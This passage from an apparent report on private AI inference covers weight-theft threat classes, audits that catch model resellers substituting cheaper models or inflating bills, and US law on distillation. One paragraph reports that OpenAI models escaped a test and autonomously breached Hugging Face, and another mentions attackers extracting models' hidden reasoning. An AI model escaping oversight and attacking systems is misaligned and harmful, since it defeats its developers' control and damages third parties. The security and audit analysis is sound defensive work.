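| OC3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Insiders and rival companies often, criminal gangs rarely |
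| OC4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Rarely |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with years, $1 billion and a state's support | Almost never |

RAND groups the attackers in OC3 because defending against them costs about the same, but some have much more to lose than others if they are caught. An employee could lose a career and a rival company could lose assets in court, while a gang abroad may have neither at risk. In OC4 and OC5, the state provides what RAND calls "legal cover". Most businesses that buy private inference would fall under OC3 at worst and could be deterred, unless a state or a gang is using one of them as a front.

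The skill that separates the lower classes is also becoming easier to acquire. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Claude models solved every hacking exercise in a set, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In an earlier study, people with AI assistance had almost never solved the harder ones. An amateur with such an agent might be able to adapt the published code for Muse's attack, which would lower the cost c in the rule for when deviating pays.

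Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system would probably withstand it. SL2 requires good ordinary practice but doesn't address insider threats. SL3 lets staff reach the weights only through a narrow interface that makes copying hard, and limits queries per account. SL4 adds hardware that protects the weights while they are in use and restricts how fast data can leave. SL5 requires storage on a completely isolated network, and RAND judged this level impossible in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) starts with the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

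Interactive private inference fits SL3 poorly. RAND recommends that the code that handles the weights offer only simple forms of access, but Delphi exchanges messages with an outside client at every layer. Client-malicious security limits what those messages can reveal, but it does not protect against bugs in the software that processes them.

Many developers are still working on the lower levels. Some have promised to secure their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's pledge to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states.

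### Other routes to the weights

Model extraction and distillation are only two of the 38 attack methods that RAND lists, which also include stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights was known as of December 2025, though RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after Meta shared it with approved researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks apparently began with people who had permission to use the files.

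The closest case from 2026 involves Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, the company reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets, according to 林. A month later, it confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 specifies that the intruder accessed incomplete model weights.

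Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money for the first attack on Fireworks. A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development machines. A company like Fireworks might one day offer private inference, and the intruders reached its customers' models without needing any weakness in cryptography.

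In July, an intruder reached internal datasets and several credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI later traced the attack to its own models, which had escaped from a test. No threat of damages could have deterred this attack, because no person had decided to carry it out.

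Insiders have mostly targeted documents and conversations. Linwei Ding, then an engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account over about a year, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge later threw out the espionage convictions and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The judge upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets. Ding received a day less than a year in prison and must repay almost $190,000, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

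In another case, prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* says the aim was to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that know-how can be worth more than any single model because a better training method improves every later model, provided the thief has the computers and staff to use it.

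### Whether a protocol flaw is the cheapest route

For a small classifier, exploiting a flaw in the protocol could cost as little as the $20,000 in query fees estimated earlier, plus the labour of adapting the attack. An exposed password may cost nothing, and RAND mentions a $180 cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, but the attacker may not find an opening to use either. Every client of a semi-honest service already has access to the protocol, so a client can deviate from it without breaking in.

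For a frontier model, almost any other way of stealing the weights is faster than attacking the protocol. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each answer supplies 100,000 equations, which is generous to the attacker. Muse's method, if it worked on such a model, would then need 10 million queries. If the time per token grew in proportion to model size from PUMA's five minutes, each query would take about 12 hours, and the whole attack would take more than 13,000 years on one installation. To finish within six months, the client would need the provider to run about 27,000 installations at once for the attack. An intruder with access to the weights could copy the two-terabyte file in under five hours over an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

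Other routes also reduce the benefit of a stronger protocol. If q is the chance that the weights leak some other way, and this is independent of what clients do, the provider's test becomes

(1 − q)·(v − v′)·L > k·Q

In the earlier example of 100,000 anonymous clients, a protocol that stopped every deviation was worth $12.6 million. If the weights have a 50% chance of leaking some other way, it is worth $6.3 million, and the highest overhead the provider should accept falls from about 2.3× to 1.6×. But poor security elsewhere is a bad reason to leave the protocol weak permanently. RAND stresses that strong defenses against one method of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. Once a provider fixes its passwords and server access, the protocol may become the easiest way to steal the weights.

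### Whether high value settles the question

The case for the strongest protection rests on the size of the possible loss. A leak of a frontier model would be permanent, and it could also harm the public if the thief removed the model's safeguards. On this view, a provider should insist on a protocol that is secure against any client, however unlikely an attack is.

Even at this scale, protection can cost more than the expected loss. A one in 1,000 chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $500,000. At an extra $0.10 per query, protection would cost that much after five million queries. Harm to the public could justify spending much more, but the company would have little financial reason to.

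Size is the more basic objection. RAND reported in 2024 that the weights of frontier models took up terabytes. That fits today's largest models, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Such a model is about 77 times as large as the 13-billion-parameter record for conventional cryptographic protocols. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed for ordinary inference. But the choice of weights depends on the input, so a private protocol has to hide it and may lose much of the saving.

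If PUMA's time per token grew in proportion to model size, one token from a trillion-parameter model would cost about $18, with three servers at $0.50 an hour each. A provider would have no customers at that price, so no client could steal the weights by deviating from the protocol.

The models that these protocols expose are therefore much smaller. However, Puri (2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 language models and found that abilities once limited to frontier systems have spread to models that run on consumer devices. This makes a 13-billion-parameter model more useful, but free models of the same size are improving too, so the value of keeping its weights secret still comes mainly from the data used to fine-tune it.

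If a leak would cost the owner $400,000, the expected loss with the 50 hospitals in the earlier example, where the chance of a leak is 4.9%, is about $20,000. Even at the extra $0.10 per query estimated for BERT, a much smaller model, that would pay for protecting fewer than 200,000 queries. With 100,000 anonymous clients and a 63% chance of a leak, the expected loss would pay for protecting about 2.5 million.

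Some small models are worth far more than they cost to build. A bank's fraud classifier may have only a million weights, but a gang that stole them could test payments in private until it found ones that pass. If the theft led to $20 million in fraudulent payments, a 1% chance of it would justify spending up to $200,000 to prevent it, enough to protect two million queries at $0.10 each. Client-malicious security is practical for a model of this size, and the stolen copy would keep its value because no free model could replace it.

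## Would providers cheat their clients?

A dishonest provider can make a little more money on every query by running a cheaper model, returning a wrong answer or inflating the bill. It can also try to learn the client's input, but this is worthwhile only if the data are valuable enough to justify the risk of getting caught.

Clients are much more likely to notice a provider trying to save money than one keeping a copy of a scan. They can compare answers with known ones and check what they paid, but they have no comparable test for whether the provider kept a copy. Measurements of real services therefore deal almost entirely with models and bills.

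### Reputation and its limits

Muse and its successors assume that the provider follows the protocol. Xu and colleagues trace this assumption to Lehmkuhl and colleagues, who considered it reasonable because the server is "usually fixed and maintained by a reputable entity", whereas thousands of clients could be anyone. Fang and colleagues attribute the provider's good conduct to "reputational constraints". In the rule for when deviating is worthwhile, this amounts to assuming a very large penalty P for a company that depends on its reputation.

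Dong and colleagues, by contrast, see no reason to believe that servers will always follow the protocol, and they warn that a wrong answer could have grave consequences for a patient. Chen and colleagues also distrust the server, and point out that it can save computing by running a poor model. The papers on both sides argue from incentives rather than measurements of how providers behave.

A penalty deters only in proportion to the chance of detection, which weakens the reputation argument. Suppose a diagnostic company processes a million scans, each worth $1 to it as training data for its next model. If it steals them and is detected, it has an 80% chance of losing $20 million in contracts. With a 10% chance of detection, the company expects to gain $900,000 and lose $1.6 million, so it has no financial reason to steal the scans. At 5%, it expects to gain $950,000 and lose $800,000, for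 a net gain of $150,000. The figures are invented, but they show that even a loss twenty times the gain may not be enough to deter theft.

Under a semi-honest protocol, the client may have practically no chance of noticing the theft from the messages. One example is the attack described earlier, in which the provider builds a faulty garbled circuit and still returns the right answer. Chen and colleagues describe another for protocols that use oblivious transfer, such as CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah. In oblivious transfer, the receiver sends two public keys but should know the secret for only one, so that it can open only one of the sender's two strings. The provider is the receiver in one step of these protocols. If it generates both keys itself, it can open both strings and learn values the client meant to hide. The client still sees two random-looking keys and gets a correct diagnosis.

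Exposure would then have to come from an employee, a leak of the stolen data or an inspection of the provider's software.

The reputation argument also weakens the case for buying private inference. A hospital that fully trusted the company's reputation could upload readable scans under a contract that forbids keeping them, which would be far cheaper. The best reply is that a semi-honest protocol leaves an honest company with no readable scans to lose in a break-in, so reputation only has to stop the company from deviating on purpose. This reply is coherent, but its strength depends on who the provider is.

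| Provider | What exposure would cost | Main temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known laboratory | A large business built on its name | Saving computing when demand is high |
| Low-margin host of open-weight models | Customers who can easily switch to another host | Compressing the model |
| Anonymous reseller | A name it can replace | Cheaper models, inflated bills, stored prompts |
| Honest firm with a hostile insider, an intruder or a government order | A great deal for the firm, often little for whoever is behind the attack | The input |

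### Well-known laboratories

Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to lose, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to check, because nobody else has their weights. Studies of resellers use the laboratory's own answers as the standard. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of official answers collected at different times and found no suspicious difference in 1,000 simulated tests for either of two models. This suggests that the official services were stable over that period, but the comparison could not reveal a laboratory that gave every customer a weaker model than it advertised.

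It is also unclear what would count as cheating. A laboratory decides what its model's name refers to, so if it compresses the model for everyone, outsiders have no original to compare it with. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mention that a provider might send requests to a less busy variant of the model simply to cope with heavy load. They still regard this as breaking an implicit contract if the provider doesn't disclose it.

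The case for trusting laboratories therefore rests on how much they could lose. The measurements neither support it nor count against it.

### Hosts of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so hosts compete mainly on price and speed. They can cut costs through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so it can fit on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor instead of two.

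Customers may hardly notice if a provider serves a quantized model instead of the original. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. Classifiers trained to tell original models from quantized ones by their text did no better than chance. But the loss is sometimes larger. Quantizing the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems from 20.4% to 15.2%.

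Open weights also make the host easier to check, because an auditor can run the original model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies this way in the summer of 2024. They sent each service 20 to 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each, then did the same with the weights Meta had published. They compared the answers to each prompt character by character, and flagged a service if its answers resembled those from Meta's weights much less than the answers within each set resembled one another. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

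The researchers flagged 11 of 31 services, when they would expect fewer than one by chance. Well-known providers did not reliably do better. Amazon failed at least one test on three of its four models, while Microsoft passed every test. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI also passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and the researchers say they shared nothing with any provider before publication.

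These results show that hosts often served something other than the published model, but they don't show that the hosts meant to deceive anyone. Gao and colleagues print three of Perplexity's answers to a prompt about a book of interviews. All three name the same publisher and year, while the answers from Meta's weights vary. That looks more like a changed randomness setting, or an error in applying one, than a different model. Cai and colleagues found that even with randomness switched off, no host's answers exactly matched those from their own copy of the model across 100 queries. They attribute this to differences in software and in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

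When Gao and colleagues wrote, only two of the nine companies had disclosed an optimisation that changes the model's answers. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar prompts, and Together used quantization. The other flagged hosts had either changed something without telling customers or failed to notice a mistake.

A host that wanted to cheat could evade this kind of test by cheating less often. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model with answers from the original, and the test became almost useless once the quantized share fell to 20%. A host could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the full model.

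### Anonymous resellers

The strongest evidence of cheating concerns unofficial resellers, which offer access to models from OpenAI, Google and other companies without saying how they get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had shut down by the time the study came out. Reputation can do little to restrain sellers that customers can't identify and that may close within a few months.

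The team tested eight models at each of three services. Their tool sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the style of the replies to a database of known models. Replies from 11 of the 24 combinations matched the wrong model. In a trial on servers the team controlled, the tool wrongly flagged honest servers 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests of honest servers would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

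Some of the 11 failures are not convincing evidence of fraud. In four of them, the replies matched a larger or newer model than the customer had paid for, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini. A reseller would gain nothing from that swap, so a routing mistake or an error in the matching is more likely. In two more, the model sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. But it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which a model that small could not have done.

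Five cases remain, far more than the tool's error rate would explain. The clearest involve DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that works through problems step by step. At two services, its replies matched those of DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, and at one of these it scored 39 points below its official result on the mathematics competition.

A service can also run the advertised model badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three services, but its score on a medical licensing exam fell from 84% to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have limited the model's reasoning to cut costs. The three scores were almost identical, so the services might instead have bought access from the same supplier. The team stresses that scores alone cannot establish the cause. It uses the term "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between the advertised and detected models,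 whatever the seller intended.

Wu and colleagues tested more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, at 20 resellers that accept cards or PayPal. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official service answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. They asked each question five times. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst reseller answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, while the official service answered all of them correctly.

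The gap between the price groups could still be chance, since one at least that large would arise about 7% of the time if price had no effect. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy at the three services they studied. They compare the trade to a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot recognise quality, so honest sellers cannot charge for it and dishonest ones drive them out.

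When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, seven gained or lost a flag. A clean result is also weak evidence of honesty, because in simulations a reseller that answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, escaped detection 96% of the time. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a low-cost test for such mixtures, evaluated on 16 models, which also estimates the share of requests sent to the substitute.

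Resellers may also overcharge. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, that would add between 2 and 30 cents to every request. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six resellers, and the charges matched the reported tokens at listed prices to the cent. At one of the six, the charges included the extra tokens, so the customer paid for text it had never sent. The reseller may have invented the tokens, or added long hidden instructions to each request and passed on the cost.

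Customers are even less able to check reasoning tokens, which many services charge for but do not show. A provider could report more reasoning than the model did, or have the model do less than the customer ordered. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit reasoning effort without a trusted reference model.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to harmless programming and setup requests, although four resellers returned commands for software tools when the request had forbidden them. An earlier study they cite, of services that route requests for AI agents, did find malicious edits and behaviour involving users' credentials, but Wu and colleagues' own requests contained no valuable credentials.

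Wu and colleagues list stored user conversations among the risks they could not measure, because a reseller can keep every prompt and still return correct answers. An ordinary reseller receives prompts as readable text, so it can copy them without an attack.

### Insiders, intruders and governments

Concern for its reputation gives an honest firm a reason to prevent attacks, but it does not deter the attacker. An employee who sells a celebrity's scan keeps the money even though the firm loses customers. Insiders and intruders don't care about saving the firm's computing costs, so they target the input or the model.

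Intrusions at AI companies are well documented, including those at Fireworks and Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues mention that a flaw in LiteLLM, software that many companies use to pass requests to models, could expose stored credentials even when the operator was honest. An intruder at an ordinary service can simply copy prompts, including old ones if the company kept them.

Semi-honest private inference already makes it much harder for an intruder to steal scans. Someone who copies the provider's records gets only masked values. To read a scan, the intruder would have to alter the protocol software, as in the attacks Chen and colleagues describe, and would learn only about scans that arrived while the altered software was running. That takes more skill than copying a database, and it leaves changed code that the firm might find. But a patient intruder on a company's development machines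 could do it without the hospital noticing.

A government that demands the provider's records faces the same obstacle, and would have to make the provider change its software. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. A smaller company might not fight, and would then deviate from the protocol despite the risk to its reputation. If the order were secret, the company could not warn its clients.

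### What changes under private inference

None of these studies tested a private inference service, where some kinds of cheating would be harder. In protocols like Delphi, the client takes part in every layer and knows its type and dimensions. The provider could not easily hide a switch to a model with half as many layers, because the client's software would have half as many steps to carry out. Storing the weights in fewer bits would save little, because both sides compute with numbers of a fixed size. Chen and colleagues' point that a poor model saves computing is therefore weaker for these protocols than for ordinary services.

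The provider could still save on development. In an earlier example, the training data for a fine-tuned model cost $400,000. A provider could skip that expense and serve the free base model. Because the base model has exactly the same layers, the client would see nothing unusual in the protocol and would learn of the swap only from worse answers.

Fully homomorphic encryption gives the provider more freedom to cheat, because the client takes no part in computing the individual layers. The provider also has a stronger incentive to run a smaller model, because each operation on encrypted data takes far more computation than in an ordinary service, so skipping it saves far more.

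Inflated bills should be easier to catch in an interactive protocol. If the client helps compute every token, it can count the tokens, including reasoning tokens it cannot read. A provider that charged for 60,000 extra tokens would have to involve the client in processing them.

Encryption also prevents a provider from recognising a test by its content. An ordinary host can look for well-known test questions and answer only those honestly, but a private inference provider sees similar random-looking data whether the client sends a test or a real patient's scan. The provider could still treat an auditor's account better than others, so clients have to mix tests with their own queries, as in Fusion.

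The number of test samples a client needs to detect cheating depends on how often the provider cheats. Suppose the promised classifier is right 95% of the time and a cheaper one 85%. The client wants an 80% chance of catching the swap and accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider. If the provider always uses the cheaper model, the client needs about 45 samples. If it does so for a random fifth of queries, accuracy falls only to 93%, and the client needs about 820. At $0.20 per query, the tests would cost $9 in the first case and $164 in the second, which a hospital could easily afford. The provider would also save only a fifth as much in the second case. These tests work best for classifiers, whose answers are right or wrong, and the client must already have correctly labeled samples.

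People who buy private inference already distrust the provider to some extent, so they are more likely than other customers to demand proof of which model it runs. An honest provider that can supply this proof, through a protocol like Conan or attested hardware, can charge more and so escape the market for lemons.

But private inference may also attract less reputable providers. A hospital that would never upload scans to an unknown company might accept one that promises not to see them. If the company's protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties, that promise depends on the company following the protocol, and an unknown company has no reputation to suggest that it will.

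## What the law deters

In the rule for when deviating is worthwhile, the law determines part of the penalty P and much of s, the chance that detection leads to a penalty. No published ruling appears to deal with deviation from a private inference protocol, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about ordinary online services. Judging by those cases, a client who extracts the weights with altered messages probably faces more legal risk than one who copies the model through permitted queries.

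### Contracts with clients

To win a claim for breach of contract, a provider must show that the client agreed to a term, broke it and caused a loss. Many AI companies forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models, and black-box extraction for that purpose clearly breaks such a term.

Enforcing the term is harder. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that companies had only suspended accounts over breaches of their terms, and that no model creator had sued for damages or an injunction. Enforcement is doubtful partly because the companies probably own no copyright in their models' weights or answers. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create a similar right, and a claim that someone broke a contract by reusing uncopyrightable text may be one of them. Henderson and Lemley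 expect courts to be even less willing to enforce terms that restrict competition than terms that forbid harmful uses. The companies' own wording also weakens their case. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, give the user any rights the company has in an answer but forbid using that answer to compete with the company.

A contract claim over protocol deviation would probably be stronger. The provider could require clients to run the protocol software unmodified and forbid any attempt to recover the weights. These terms restrict what a client does to the provider's computers, not how it uses an answer it has paid for, so the objections about copyright and competition are weaker.

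The contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it may not cover a reseller's customers and does not cover a stranger who later downloads the stolen weights. A provider also cannot make up for a low chance of detection by writing a huge penalty into the contract, because US courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it works as a punishment. This limits the "adversarial level agreements" discussed earlier, which set damages in advance.

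### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone obtained, used or disclosed it improperly, for example by theft or deception. Reverse engineering does not count as improper.

Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* why trade secret law fits distillation badly. A distiller collects answers that anyone with an account could get, which are hard to call secret. The best counterargument is that thousands of coordinated accounts reveal more than any normal customer could learn. In Compulife v. Newman, a federal appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass copying of online life insurance quotes, even though each quote was public. But those quotes came from a proprietary database, and the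 case also involved allegations of copied software code. Sokhansanj therefore treats the case as the outer limit of the argument and thinks a claim over distillation is very unlikely to succeed.

According to the same commentary, the case would be different if distillers obtained something ordinary users never see, such as a model's full private reasoning. In July, Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that attackers had made its models write out encrypted reasoning. That campaign may therefore support a stronger claim than ordinary distillation.

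A provider should have an even stronger claim against a client who recovers its weights by altering messages. This is an extrapolation, since Sokhansanj does not discuss private inference. No customer is supposed to receive the weights, and the provider uses cryptography to withhold them. The client gets them by passing off false shares as genuine, which looks a lot like deception.

A client could plausibly defend the attack as reverse engineering, which normally means taking apart a product one has lawfully bought. Feeding false values into a live computation on someone else's server is different, but a court might not accept that distinction, especially if the contract did not cover the issue.

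The other defence is that the provider did too little to protect its secret. Muse's attack and its code have been public since 2021, and a provider that still runs a semi-honest protocol has knowingly left itself exposed. A 1970 federal appeals court decision helps the provider here. Photographers had flown over an unfinished DuPont chemical plant to learn about a secret process. The court held that they had used improper means, although they had not trespassed, and that DuPont did not have to pay for a roof over the building site. A provider could likewise argue that client-malicious security would have cost too much, though this argument weakens as that protection gets cheaper.

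If the theft was wilful and malicious, a court can award up to three times the ordinary damages. The hospital in the earlier example stood to gain $200,000, and attacking would stop being profitable at a penalty of about $1.6 million. If the court based damages on the hospital's gain, it could award at most $600,000, and the attack would still be profitable unless lost business made up the difference. If it based them on the provider's $1 million loss, it could award up to $3 million, which would be enough to make the attack unprofitable.

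Stealing trade secrets is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years for an individual. Actual sentences can be far shorter. The former Google engineer Linwei Ding received less than a year.

### Hacking law and copyright

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021 in Van Buren v. United States. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database. Under this ruling, users go beyond their access only if they enter a part of the system that is closed to them, whatever their purpose.

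A client who merely breaks the terms of use is therefore unlikely to violate the CFAA. Sokhansanj thinks a CFAA claim is more promising when a provider cuts off a distiller who then returns through false accounts or proxies. In United States v. Cuomo, an appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. Henderson and Lemley are less hopeful about the CFAA, but they mainly consider whether it can enforce terms of use.

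A deviating client may have a valid account, so a court would have to decide whether the weights were off limits to it. The provider would argue that the protocol exists to keep the client away from them. After Van Buren, the client might succeed by replying that a semi-honest protocol accepts any share it receives, so the client bypassed no barrier and only disobeyed an instruction.

A protocol secure against malicious clients checks every share and rejects false ones, which would weaken a cheating client's defense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The check also defeats almost every attack, but the CFAA covers attempts as well. A provider that uses this stronger protection may therefore have a stronger legal case.

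Copyright offers much less protection. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, but a training algorithm produces the weights automatically. Henderson and Lemley add that weights are probably functional, like a procedure, which copyright does not protect either. A model's answers also lack a human author. Meta still sent copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted its leaked Llama model in 2023. It eventually gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

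The last column of the table is an inference from these cases and commentaries.

| Legal basis | Black-box extraction | Protocol deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Often a clear breach, but courts may not enforce the term | Stronger, if the contract requires unmodified software |
| Trade secrets | Weak, because any customer can get the answers | Fairly strong, because no customer receives the weights |
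| CFAA | Possible if the client uses false accounts or evades a ban | Uncertain, but stronger if the protocol checks the shares |
| Copyright | Very weak | Weak, because the weights may not qualify |

### Washington's response to distillation

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, says existing laws are probably not enough against state-affiliated extraction on an industrial scale. The White House and Congress began to respond in April 2026, but almost all their work so far concerns information and guidance.

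On 23 April, the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on distillation by foreign companies. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the government to sharing information with AI companies, developing best practices with them and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposes no penalty. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

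The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks", and the government would then publish a list of them. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to supply. The president could also freeze attackers' US assets.

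The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. The bill still has to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. Just Security reported that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

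As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) could cover some protocol deviation. It counts weights among a model's capabilities, and its definition of an attack includes queries that get around technical controls in order to replicate a model or train another one. A foreign client that recovered weights from a private inference service to run its own copy would probably be covered. A gang that wanted a fraud classifier's weights only to find payments that pass might not be, because it would not be building a model. The bill would not cover a US hospital, since the sanctions apply only to foreign entities.

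Officials could infer an attacker's purpose from the volume and timing of its queries, the coordination of its accounts, and its focus on particular model abilities. Under private inference, a provider could still supply evidence of volume, timing, and coordination, but it could not see which abilities the queries targeted.

An October bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, contains no comparable sanctions. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing among developers.

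No known sanction or export listing over distillation has followed. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. A month later, a White House official publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). By mid-October there had still been no listing over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

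The Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List in late November, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department's stated reason, which Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes, was a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing hardware. US agencies also accuse Alibaba, among other firms, of copying models through distillation, but the stated reason for the listing was unrelated to that accusation.

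Technical defences, rather than the law, seem to have hurt the distillers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The report relies on one anonymous source for this. A new US rule on access to overseas computing power threatens to delay the model further. Just Security argues that private defences alone cannot change the incentives, because only the government can impose large enough costs. Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would stop distillation and thinks they may work better as punishment or as a tool of foreign policy. Nobody has yet tried sanctions, so the evidence from 2026 cannot show whether they would deter distillation.

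### What a provider risks

A provider that promises one model and runs a cheaper one breaks its contract, and so does one that promises not to see a scan and then unmasks it. The client's damages may be small. For a substituted model, they might be only the difference in price, unless a wrong diagnosis harmed someone. Providers also commonly cap their liability, often at a year's fees, although courts may refuse to enforce the cap in cases of deliberate fraud.

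Consumer protection law can apply to the same conduct even if the client does not sue. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them, without proving that the company meant to deceive. A false claim that "we cannot see your data" would be a clear example.

The FTC's case against the video-calling company Zoom is the nearest precedent. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should let only the participants see a meeting. The FTC alleged in 2020 that Zoom kept keys that could have let it access its customers' meetings. Zoom settled by agreeing to run a security programme and have an independent assessor review it every two years. It paid no fine to the FTC, which generally cannot impose one for a first deception of this kind. Breaking such a settlement, however, can bring a penalty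 of more than $50,000 per violation. Zoom later paid $85 million, about 3% of one year's revenue, to settle private lawsuits over this and other privacy and security complaints.

Outsiders could also examine Zoom's design, and journalists questioned its encryption claims months before the FTC acted. A provider that secretly swapped in a faulty garbled circuit would leave journalists much less to find.

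Data protection law carries larger penalties. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes scans for a hospital may use them only as the hospital instructs. If it uses them for its own purposes, it is legally responsible for that use in its own right. The maximum fine is then €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

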